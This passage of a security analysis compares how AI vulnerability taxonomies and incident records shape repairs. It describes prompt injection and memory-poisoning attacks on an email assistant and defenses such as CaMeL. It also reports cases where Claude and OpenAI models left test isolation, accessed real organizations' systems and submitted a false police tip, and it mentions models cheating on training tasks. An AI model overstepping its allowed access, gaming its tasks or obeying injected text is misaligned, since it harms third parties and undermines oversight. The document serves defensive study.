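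An engineer who started from CWE-1426 would therefore be more likely to consider permissions. But MITRE discourages analysts from using this label for real vulnerabilities, partly because they often misinterpret it, and recommends CWE-77 for most cases of prompt injection. By July 2026, only three CVE records had the CWE-1426 label, according to GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database.

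The security engineer's label, missing authorization (CWE-862), leads to different advice. CWE recommends dividing a product into areas by user role, enforcing access checks on the server and denying access by default. For the related weakness of running with unnecessary privileges (CWE-250), it recommends using the lowest privileges the task needs and dropping any extra ones as soon as possible. Almost all of this advice is architectural, and none of it would stop a stranger's email from misleading the model, but it would limit what the model could do afterward.

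MITRE has begun to bring these labels together. In April 2026 it published a view called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which contains 17 weaknesses. Four are specific to AI, and the other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses that often occur in AI products, including missing authorization and unnecessary privileges. The view also lists "Excessive Agency", a term from AI security, as another name for unnecessary privileges, so a developer who knows only the AI term can now find the older remedies.

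### Lists of attacks and risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, published its third list of the ten biggest risks in language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection came first again, but Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

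According to Cyber Security News, the project gave roughly 75% of the weight to a vote by practitioners and 25% to incident data. Suppose that both parts run from 0 to 1, and that prompt injection gets the highest possible vote and has no incidents:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

A risk with the most incidents would then need two-thirds of the highest vote to tie (0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75), so the ranking mainly measures what practitioners worry about.

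OWASP explains the gap by saying that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but labeling could also contribute. An analyst who files cases by consequence would put the tax return leak under sensitive information disclosure, which came second.

OWASP's advice on prompt injection is nearly the opposite of CWE's. In Coker's summary, OWASP tells developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. Both classifications use the same name, so the name alone can't determine which type of defense an engineer chooses. The remedies each organization lists under it matter more.

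Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. OWASP attributes the problem to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and recommends giving a model fewer tools, with narrower functions and permissions. For the email assistant, this advice would lead to much the same repair as the advice on prompt injection.

In December 2025, OWASP published a second list, for AI agents. It includes "Agent Goal Hijack", "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Identity and Privilege Abuse", and the tax return leak could go under any of the three. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a software vendor's guide, explains that the first list covers a model used as one component of an application, and the second covers a model that acts through tools. Many real incidents don't clearly belong to one list or the other, and OWASP advises developers to read both. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026)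 has also mapped its language-model list to the agent list, CWE and MITRE ATLAS, so an engineer can find related entries across them.

ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems, records prompt injection as a technique, meaning something an attacker does, so the entry doesn't have to specify what was wrong with the product. The countermeasures it lists include guardrails and training, as well as limits on an agent's tools when it handles untrusted data.

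Microsoft's AI Red Team published *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. The taxonomy lists prompt injection from outside content separately from incorrect permissions, excessive agency and insufficient isolation, so an analyst could record both the model's mistake and flaws in the surrounding system. Its recommended designs combine protection against injected text with isolation and control over an agent's sequence of actions.

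The same document describes a test on an email assistant with a memory. The team planted a malicious instruction in the memory by email, and the assistant later followed it in 40% of trials. When the team made a seemingly harmless change to the assistant's instructions, encouraging it to check its memory before answering, the rate rose above 80%.

| Classification | Where the tax return leak could go | Kind of remedy attached |
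|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427 | Improper neutralization of input | Model-level, apart from the examples |
| CWE-1426 | Unvalidated output | One architectural, three model-level |
| CWE-862 and CWE-250 | Missing authorization, or unnecessary privileges | Almost all architectural |
| OWASP list for language models | Prompt injection, information disclosure or excessive agency | Mainly architectural for prompt injection and excessive agency |
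| OWASP list for agents | Goal hijack, tool misuse or privilege abuse | Mainly architectural |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, as an attacker's technique | Both |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Injection from outside content, plus incorrect permissions | Both |

### Why prompt injection may not be like SQL injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* makes the most direct argument that the wrong comparison leads to the wrong repair. In it, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that comparing the two is dangerous. He had noticed that many security professionals with web application experience misunderstood prompt injection because they assumed it was the same kind of problem as SQL injection.

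His example is a recruitment system that uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does. This looks like SQL injection, because the system has treated data as an instruction.

Engineers can fix SQL injection with parameterized queries because a database handles commands and values separately. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark part of the text as data, or train the model to give that part less weight, but the model still processes all of the text in the same way. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

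David C suggests another label, the "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. The email assistant fits this description well because it could open the customer's files and the stranger couldn't. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so he expects some risk to remain after any repair.

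Under the new label, developers should start with safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't depend on a model's judgment. He recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the email assistant would lose access to the customer's files as soon as it opened a stranger's message.

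CWE's entry for confused deputies (CWE-441) similarly recommends that an intermediary keep track of who started a request and pass that identity on to the target. If the assistant did this, the file store would receive the stranger's identity along with the request for the tax return and reject it.

Measures that make attacks harder, such as marking outside text, come after these limits. David C also recommends logging what the model reads and does, because an attacker usually needs several attempts, and failed tool requests may reveal the early ones. If an organization can't accept the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job, which is not a conclusion anyone would draw about databases from a case of SQL injection.

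The comparison understates how much of a problem SQL injection still is. David C writes that it is now rare in websites, yet it ranked second on the 2025 CWE Top 25.

### The case for the injection label

MITRE's entry for CWE-1426 gives a reason to keep comparing prompt injection to ordinary injection. It says that many reported cases look like ordinary injection, except that the malicious text reaches the vulnerable component through a model instead of directly from the attacker. It compares them to "second-order" SQL injection, where a program stores an attacker's text and later builds a command from it. If a calculator program runs whatever code a model gives it, the developer can fix the calculator without solving the problem of models that can be confused.

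MITRE also questions how much the lack of a boundary between instructions and data matters for classification. In a note in the 2026 AI view, it argues that CWE describes most weaknesses by insecure behavior, whether the behavior comes from design, code, configuration or data. On this argument, a product that follows instructions from strangers has a weakness regardless of how its model works. That is reasonable for labeling, but an engineer choosing a repair needs to know whether a complete one exists, which is David C's point.

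The injection label also has practical advantages. Web developers already know to distrust outside text, and from the label they can tell that a model's input needs the same caution. MITRE allows CWE-1427 as a label for vulnerabilities, so analysts can count cases.

The word "injection" can also lead engineers to change a system's design instead of adding filters. The best repair for SQL injection, the parameterized query, is a design change. An engineer who took the comparison seriously might look outside the model for a similar way to separate commands from data. "Neutralization" is more misleading because it suggests cleaning the text until it is safe.

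### Changing what the model does with the text

Model-level defenses work at several points between the stranger's email and the assistant's action. The developer can first train the model on examples in which outside text contains an instruction, rewarding it for continuing with the user's request. When an email arrives, a classifier can look for hidden instructions and block the message if it finds any. If the email passes, the system can mark its text as data before the model reads it. A second classifier can check the model's answer or proposed action before the system carries it out.

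Some of these measures take little effort and appear very effective in tests. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024, Microsoft) reports that marking outside text reduced the success rate of test attacks from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on the models' ordinary work. David C cites this research as an example of making attacks harder. The assistant can keep all its functions, which is a considerable advantage over taking permissions away.

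A rate of 2% is still high for an assistant with access to private files. If an attacker emails 100 customers and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The true rate may also be higher. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

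### Changing what the text can make the system do

The alternative is to accept that the model may follow the hidden line and design the system so that doing so has little effect. David C points to *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. The paper describes a system called CaMeL, which divides the assistant's work between two models and an ordinary program.

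Suppose the customer asks for a summary of their unread messages:

1. The first model sees only the customer's request. It writes a short program that fetches the unread messages, has them summarized and displays the result.
2. The second model reads the messages and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't open a file or send anything.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first model's program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
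4. Before any action with consequences, the interpreter checks this record against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

The hidden line in the stranger's email reaches only the second model. It can spoil the summary, perhaps by making the model leave out an important message. But the program has no step that opens the file store or sends an email, and the second model can't add one, so the tax return stays in the file store even if the model follows the hidden line.

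On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defense. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and that providers usually charge for. Someone also has to write the security policies, and if these are too strict, customers will have to approve many harmless actions and may stop reading what they approve.

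Some requests don't fit the design. A customer might ask the assistant to carry out the instructions in their accountant's latest email. The first model can't plan those steps without reading the email, which would remove the protection.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the CaMeL paper, describes six general designs. They share the principle that after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with consequences. The table applies the designs to the email assistant.

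| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Summaries, because the model can't read the mail |
| Plan, then execute | The model decides on its steps before it reads any mail and can't add more | Help with tasks that depend on what an email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as "urgent" or "not urgent" | Details that don't fit the permitted answers |
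| Dual model | One model uses the tools, another reads the mail, and ordinary code passes text between them without showing it to the first | Flexible plans that change with the content |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, as in CaMeL | Tasks that the model can't plan in advance |
| Context minimization | The system removes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed | Follow-up questions about the removed text |

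These patterns don't protect equally well. For example, a customer might ask a "plan, then execute" assistant to summarize their mail and send the summary to their accountant. An instruction hidden in the mail couldn't change the recipient, but it could put false information in the summary. The paper supports its patterns with worked cases, including an email and calendar assistant, but doesn't measure how many attacks each pattern stops. CaMeL's figures are therefore better evidence of a defense's drawbacks, though they come from one set of tasks.

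A company could also combine the two kinds of defense, using CaMeL's separation to protect the file store and training the second model to write honest summaries. If the budget covers only one, the architectural defense is the safer one to build first for an assistant that can send private files, because its protection doesn't depend on guessing how the next attacker will word an email.

### Twelve vulnerability records

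Vendors' repairs are a rough check on whether the label determines the defense. In mid-October 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 CVE records under CWE-1427, and CIRCL listed 29 about a month later. The table covers ten records with this label, some of which also have other labels, and two without it.

One of the two, described in GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, is a flaw in an AI plug-in for the messaging product Mattermost. The other is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an outsider's email could make the assistant leak private data. It closely resembles the tax return case.

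The records usually list the version that fixed the flaw but rarely describe what the patch changed. The last column is therefore this report's own classification of the kind of repair each flaw needs, based on its description.

| Product and record | Label | What was wrong | Vendor's fix, as recorded | Kind of fix implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2026-96893 | CWE-1427 | A user could insert content into an AI agent's instructions | Three patched versions | Unclear, perhaps model-level |
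| Eclipse Theia, CVE-2026-46580 | CWE-829 (including functions from an untrusted source), CWE-1427 | Files in a downloaded project could replace the agent's instructions automatically | Version 1.71.0 | Architectural |
| Eclipse Theia, CVE-2026-44688 | CWE-1427, CWE-829 | The agent could take file names for instructions | Version 1.71.0 | Either |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-78379 | CWE-1427 | A prompt could bypass the step that asks a person for consent | Version 0.8.5 | Architectural |
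| Amazon Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-115415 | CWE-1427 | A prompt could switch off the masking of secrets | Version 0.8.6, and users should replace exposed credentials | Architectural and organizational |
| nnU-Net, CVE-2026-44246 | CWE-1427 | Anyone who filed a bug report could influence an agent able to run commands | Version 2.4.1 | Architectural |
| MCP Calculate Server, CVE-2026-44717 | CWE-94 (code injection), CWE-1427 | A calculator ran its input as code | Version 0.1.1 | Architectural |
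| Vibe-Trading, CVE-2026-114107 | CWE-1427 | The system ran a model's commands with full privileges and no approval | Version 0.1.7 | Architectural |
| MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 | CWE-1427 | A model could confirm its own dangerous commands | None listed | Architectural |
| Lavish, CVE-2026-102344 | CWE-73, CWE-306, CWE-346, CWE-1427 | A local server did not check who was sending requests | Version 0.1.43 | Architectural |
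| Mattermost, CVE-2025-31363 | CWE-1426 | The plug-in did not restrict which domains the model could contact | Affects only versions up to a stated number | Architectural |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), CVE-2025-32711 | CWE-77 | An attacker could make the assistant disclose information | Microsoft repaired its own servers, with no action needed from customers | Not stated |

Nine of the 12 descriptions call for an architectural repair, including eight of the ten under CWE-1427, even though CWE-1427 recommends filters, training or better prompts. Whoever wrote the descriptions seems to have based the repair on the particular fault rather than the label. In the Vibe-Trading record, for instance, VulnCheck used only the prompt injection label but described a missing approval step and a missing list of permitted commands.

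This sample is too small to establish what caused any of the repairs. It also isn't random, because the way flaws get CVE numbers probably favors architectural faults. The CVE Program's rules normally exclude the bypass of an imperfect filter, so if a cleverly worded email misled a model and nothing else failed, the case may never get a record. A company can also retrain a model on its own servers without publishing anything. The patches themselves may differ from what the descriptions imply. For example, nnU-Net's developers could have reworded the agent's prompt and left its permissions unchanged.

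Three of the records show how an architectural defense can fail. Amazon's tools had a consent step and a way to hide secrets, and MoviePilot asked for confirmation of dangerous commands. In each case, the model could turn the protection off or give the confirmation itself, so an attacker who could manipulate the model could also get past the safeguard.

The label alone is also a poor guide to how serious a flaw is. Vibe-Trading's flaw, which let an attacker run commands with full privileges, scored 8.7 out of 10 on the current version of CVSS. CIRCL lists another CWE-1427 flaw, in a monitoring product called REMS, that scored 5.3 because it only revealed the assistant's hidden instructions. Vibe-Trading's flaw was much worse because of what the model had permission to do, and a manager who counted both flaws as prompt injection would miss that difference.

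At least one of the 29 records looks mislabeled. Johnson Controls used CWE-1427 for an installer flaw that lets an attacker hijack the search for program files. The description doesn't otherwise mention AI, and the company may have meant CWE-427, the entry for an uncontrolled search path. A single error like this affects more than 3% of the 29 records, though it would hardly matter among the thousands of records for cross-site scripting.

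Several of the records link to the patch code, including those for Lavish and for a coding agent called DeepSeek-Reasonix. A researcher could have two engineers classify each patch without seeing the CWE label, then compare similar flaws that different organizations had labeled differently. The researcher would also need the dates when the vendor wrote the patch and when someone chose the label. The GitLab record, for example, already had both the label and the patched versions when it was published, so it doesn't show whether the label or the patch came first.

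## Case records: what organizations did after AI incidents

AI incident records can contain more information about repairs than vulnerability records do, depending on who keeps them. Journalists mostly report what a company announced, while engineers, who have to get the product working again, record which component failed. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also published accounts of what their own models had done to outside systems. Anthropic changed the label for one group of its cases within six weeks while most of the facts stayed the same, which makes that group unusually useful evidence.

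### Responses in the news

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, gathered 9,705 news articles about AI failures from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's news monitor. They had a language model extract every action taken in response to the failures, and it found such actions in 6,893 of the articles. The model then gave each of those articles up to five labels from a list of 32, for a total of 23,994 labels, or about 3.5 per article.

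The list began as MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which sorts 831 measures recommended in 13 published frameworks. Many responses in the news had no place in it, so Popchanovska and colleagues added four categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as disabling a feature or pausing a product
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation
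- avoidance and denial, in which an organization rejects responsibility or repeats that it followed the law

Together, these and two smaller additions received 9,629 labels, or 40% of the total. The people who write frameworks seem to have overlooked much of what happens after an incident, although a denial is not really a "mitigation" in the ordinary sense. Despite the study's title, the counts measure how often people used each type of response, not whether it worked.

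These counts also can't show which failures led to which repairs. Each article counts separately, so one lawsuit that many newspapers cover can outweigh several repairs that got little coverage. The response may also come from someone who has no control over the AI. When lawyers submitted documents with citations that a chatbot had invented, courts fined them, in one case $31,000. The fines may persuade lawyers to check their citations, but they don't show whether any developer changed its model.

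Even a detailed article can leave the repair unclear. From a story about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the language model extracted nine actions and statements, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and the use of machine learning to find harmful content. A reader can't tell whether YouTube also changed the software that chose the videos. Popchanovska and colleagues rightly told the model not to infer anything that an article didn't state, so their data omit any repair that nobody announced.

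The new categories also mix different kinds of fix. "System and feature restrictions" covers disabling a feature (usually architectural), withdrawing a whole model (organizational) and refusing certain kinds of question (often a model-level filter). Readers therefore can't use that label to tell whether companies prefer to change the model or the system around it.

### Who gets a response

Whether an organization responds to an AI incident may depend more on the people involved than on the technical fault. Richards and colleagues (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that the likelihood and type of response varied with who had built the system, who had been harmed and how badly. Being able to identify who was responsible did not necessarily lead to more accountability. However, the database seldom records technical causes, so the researchers could hardly have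 tested whether the type of fault also mattered.

Few entries in the database include an official response. If an entry has none, the company may have done nothing, or the editors may not have found its statement.

*What Comes After Harm?* grouped the reparative actions in AIAAIC incidents by whether they aimed to acknowledge the harm, attribute responsibility, provide remedies, or change the system. Across 1,060 incidents, the actions were mostly early and symbolic, and few were structural. Some of that gap is probably real, but the records may also undercount structural changes, because an apology has to be public to be useful, while a company gains little by announcing that it has narrowed its software's permissions.

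### What engineers record

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incidents in products built from several AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that answers questions from them. They took 97 reports from open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies. Two researchers sorted the incidents by where in the product the failure began.

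| Where the failure began | Incidents | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding documents) | 38 | An outdated search index |
| Generation (the language model's answer) | 31 | Invented content when the documents are poor |
| Tools | 29 | One slow service holds up the whole product |
| Orchestration (coordinating the steps) | 28 | Endless retries |
| Integration (passing data between components) | 24 | Data in the wrong format |

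At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new model for representing text as numbers, but customers' questions still went through the old one. The search tool could no longer match questions to documents properly, so the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. A journalist would probably have reported that a chatbot was making things up, and an analyst with only that article might have labeled the case a hallucination and recommended a better language model. Paul and Nandy label it a retrieval failure, which leads much more directly to the right repair, using the same model for the index and the questions.

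They propose five remedies, none of which retrains the model. A "circuit breaker" stops sending requests to a component that keeps failing. Isolation gives each component its own share of memory and other resources, and typed interfaces reject data in the wrong format. These three change the surrounding system. The other two check the quality or meaning of a component's output, so they are closer to the model-level filters in the email example.

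To test the remedies, Paul and Nandy introduced faults into a test system with six components. With circuit breakers, a failure reached an average of 0.4 components instead of 3.8. Combining three or more remedies shortened recovery to 8.4 minutes, from 28.7 with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy concede that basic monitoring is an easy baseline to beat. They also took the faults from the list of failures that the remedies were meant to address. Their results support the remedies as engineering ideas but don't show which fixes the organizations adopted.

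The emphasis on architecture probably comes largely from which incidents they selected. They included only incidents with a documented root cause, in products with at least two interacting AI components, so a model misbehaving on its own would not qualify. They then classified each incident by the boundary between components where it started, and naming a boundary naturally suggests putting a check there. Many of the engineers who wrote the reports were also presumably using a model that another company had trained, so they could not retrain it.

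An incident can still fit more than one category. An analyst could file the tax return leak under retrieval, which includes harmful text inserted into a model's input, or under tools, which includes excessive permissions. The two researchers agreed closely (kappa 0.84), but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences.

At least one of the examples can't have happened quite as Paul and Nandy describe it. They report that a number changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between Python and TypeScript programs, and so failed a test for equality. In the number format that both languages normally use, those are the same value. The error doesn't affect the main categories, but outsiders can't check the 53 company incidents.

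*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers a narrower kind of failure, outages in services that run models for users. Paul and Nandy cite its finding that about 60% of 156 serious incidents came from the inference engine, the software that produces the model's answers, and that roughly 40% of those were timeouts. About 28% of the incidents required an urgent code change. In many others, engineers rerouted traffic, rebalanced the machines or added capacity.

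The researchers report that their taxonomy guided later improvements, such as routing requests by available capacity, and that these improvements reduced the impact of incidents. This is one of the few direct claims that a taxonomy of AI failures changed what an organization fixed. The claim is plausible because the people who classified the incidents worked closely with those who ran the service, but a comparison with a similar service whose engineers had no taxonomy would make it much stronger. Because the taxonomy classifies outages, it also can't guide engineers toward fixing false or harmful answers, which can occur while the service is running normally.

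| Source | Who wrote the records | What the categories describe | Kinds of fix the records can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Journalists | The response | Announced ones, especially restrictions, legal action, payments and denials |
| AI Incident Database | Journalists and editors | Mainly the harm and the parties | Official statements, when someone has attached them |
| Paul and Nandy | Engineers | The component where the failure began | Architectural changes and checks on output, as proposals |
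| Inference outage study | Engineers | The part of the service that failed | Changes to code, routing and capacity |

The fixes in press records and engineering records therefore differ partly because the records cover different incidents. A fair comparison would need the same incident in both. The laboratories' disclosures come closer to allowing one because they describe specific events, several of which journalists also covered.

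### Anthropic's changing label

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

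The models had been doing exercises that involved breaking into a practice target. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside company that ran the exercises had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because the models appeared to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend.)

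That explanation became harder to maintain on August 4, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration couldn't explain those actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues.

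On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its first claim, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded incident, with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now described the incidents as two kinds of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. By then it had also found a fourth incident.

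Anthropic changed its explanation from a misconfiguration at another company's site to a flaw in its own model. The second explanation is more embarrassing for a model developer, so the change does not look like blame avoidance. But Anthropic had reason to expect scrutiny, because it was arranging an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and METR might well have rejected the original label.

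### The October report and the Medicare portal

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases that the company considers much less severe. They involved real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic sorted the cases by what the model did: running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data, or getting around limits on its own web tool.

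In July, Anthropic instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form, which the model used to submit an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police department said that the tip had been marked as spam and that nobody had investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission in its logs on September 28, more than two months later.

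Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the company says its new tools blocked every case it described. Rijo also notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected. A later report with fewer cases would therefore be weak evidence that the fixes had worked.

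OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred.

The best-known of OpenAI's cases began on June 18, when a model researching Australian healthcare costs entered a Medicare statistics portal. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the event a "hack" and said the model had also written files to a government server, which investigators were still examining. Both sides said there was no evidence that it had reached personal records.

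Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI notified the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a public inbox, and later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues in mid-September. Press coverage of the Medicare case concentrates on the delay in notification, so it documents how OpenAI notified people much more fully than what it repaired.

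### Coding the fixes

The next table compares the causes and categories, and the one after it lists the fixes. The coding of each fix is this report's own. It uses the same three kinds of fix as the email example, with these rules for less obvious cases:

- Changes to the model's practice tasks or instructions are model-level.
- A monitor that judges the model's behavior and then blocks an action or ends a run counts as "both".
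- Pauses, notifications, outside reviews, and tests or monitoring that only inform staff are organizational.
- A rule for outside partners counts as whatever kind of fix it requires them to make.

| Case | Stated cause | Category used |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security exercises | An open internet connection, instructions that denied it existed, and no stated limits on targets; later also the models' biased reasoning and recklessness | Operational failure (July 30), operational failure and alignment issues (August 31), misalignment (September 9) |
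| Anthropic's October cases | Insufficient alignment training for some skills; for the police tip, also instructions that did not rule out forms | Four types of unintended model action |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | A research task during which the model went beyond public data | A "hack", in the prime minister's words |

The cause in the middle row comes from Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"), which reports Anthropic's view that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

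| Case | When | Fix | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security exercises | April, before discovery | Stopped changing training tasks for about a month, then repaired and rechecked them | Model-level |
| | From April, mostly before discovery | Blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default | Architectural |
| | From April, before discovery | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Organizational |
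| | July 23 | Stopped all cybersecurity evaluations | Organizational |
| | July 27 | Began notifying the affected organizations | Organizational |
| | July 30 | Promised more training on the behavior of Mythos 5 | Model-level |
| | By August 31 | Added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test and ends the run | Both |
| | By August 31 | Moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation | Architectural |
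| | By August 31 | Paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks | Organizational |
| | By August 31 | Expanded after-the-fact monitoring of internal use | Organizational |
| | By August 31 | Began building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards | Organizational |
| | By August 31 | Began tightening the rules for dismissing warnings about training tasks | Model-level |
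| | By August 31 | Asked partners to run tests without internet access by default and verify this each time | Architectural |
| | By August 31 | Asked partners to state permitted targets and actions in the instructions | Model-level |
| | By August 31 | Asked partners to use monitoring that ends a run if it goes out of scope | Both |
| | By August 31 | Asked partners to test the isolation and confirm that each exercise is solvable | Organizational |
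| | By September 9 | Added pre-release tests for the two behaviors | Organizational |
| | By September 9 | Expanded alignment training and renewed work on faulty training tasks | Model-level |
| | By September 9 | Agreed to METR's independent investigation | Organizational |
| October cases | By October 9 | Turned off live internet access for internal evaluations | Architectural |
| | By October 9 | Checked that new blocking tools would have stopped the described cases | Both |
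| | By October 9 | Notified the agencies and briefed the White House | Organizational |
| Medicare portal | September 10 | Notified the Australian government | Organizational |
| | Mid-September | Introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues, not specific to this case | Organizational |

Anthropic listed 16 responses to the incidents it discovered in the security exercises. Eight are organizational, four are model-level, two are architectural and two are both. These totals depend on how finely the company divided its list and don't measure how much each fix matters. Anthropic believed the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, so either of the two architectural fixes may do more than several of the others combined.

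Some of the coding is debatable too. The new pre-release tests count as organizational because a test doesn't change the model. Counting them as model-level would bring the September label closer to the fixes announced with it.

### Whether the label explains the fix

Anthropic's fixes appear to follow its labels. While it called the incidents an operational failure, it stopped the tests and concentrated on isolation and monitoring. When it called them misalignment, it announced tests for the two behaviors and more alignment training. This comes close to evidence that could separate the influence of a label from that of cost, since Anthropic had roughly the same tools in July and September.

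The timing weakens that reading. Anthropic stopped the evaluations a week before it published any label, and it had begun repairing its training tasks in April, about three months before it discovered the incidents. Staff must have had some working description of the problem before July 30, but the public record doesn't include it. Anthropic also promised more training in the same report where it called the incidents operational.

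Anthropic kept the earlier fixes, isolation and monitoring, after the relabeling, and argued that a model should also behave well when those defenses fail. The relabeling seems to have added work on the model without reducing work on the system around it. A company with less money might have had to choose between the two.

The new pre-release tests are the change most likely to have resulted from the label. They target the two behaviors Anthropic had just named, and the company said its earlier testing had not anticipated the incidents. But the same investigation produced both the label and the evidence for it, so engineers who had seen Mythos 5 continue despite signs that its targets were real might have built the same tests even if everyone had still called the incidents operational.

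The repair of training tasks fits the rival explanation that the available repair influences the diagnosis. These tasks reward the model for success, and a model could pass some of them by cheating. On August 31, Anthropic suggested that such faults had contributed to the incidents. To support this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model behaved much worse than the company's released models.

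By September 9, the evidence was more mixed. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had not become more common during training, which suggested that the tasks did not directly encourage it. The company kept repairing the tasks, which is sensible because faulty tasks may well encourage recklessness and other problems. But the repair did not depend on that part of the diagnosis, because Anthropic had already built the review process and had good reasons to use it whatever had caused these incidents.

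In October, Anthropic's fix did not match its labels. It named the cases after things the model had done and said its alignment training was insufficient for some skills, but then it cut off internet access. The most likely explanation is speed, since a company can close a connection almost immediately, while training a model to use websites responsibly takes much longer and may not work.

Anthropic's tests show why it might not want to rely on training. When it simulated parts of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but an evaluation that leaves internet access open would still be very risky.

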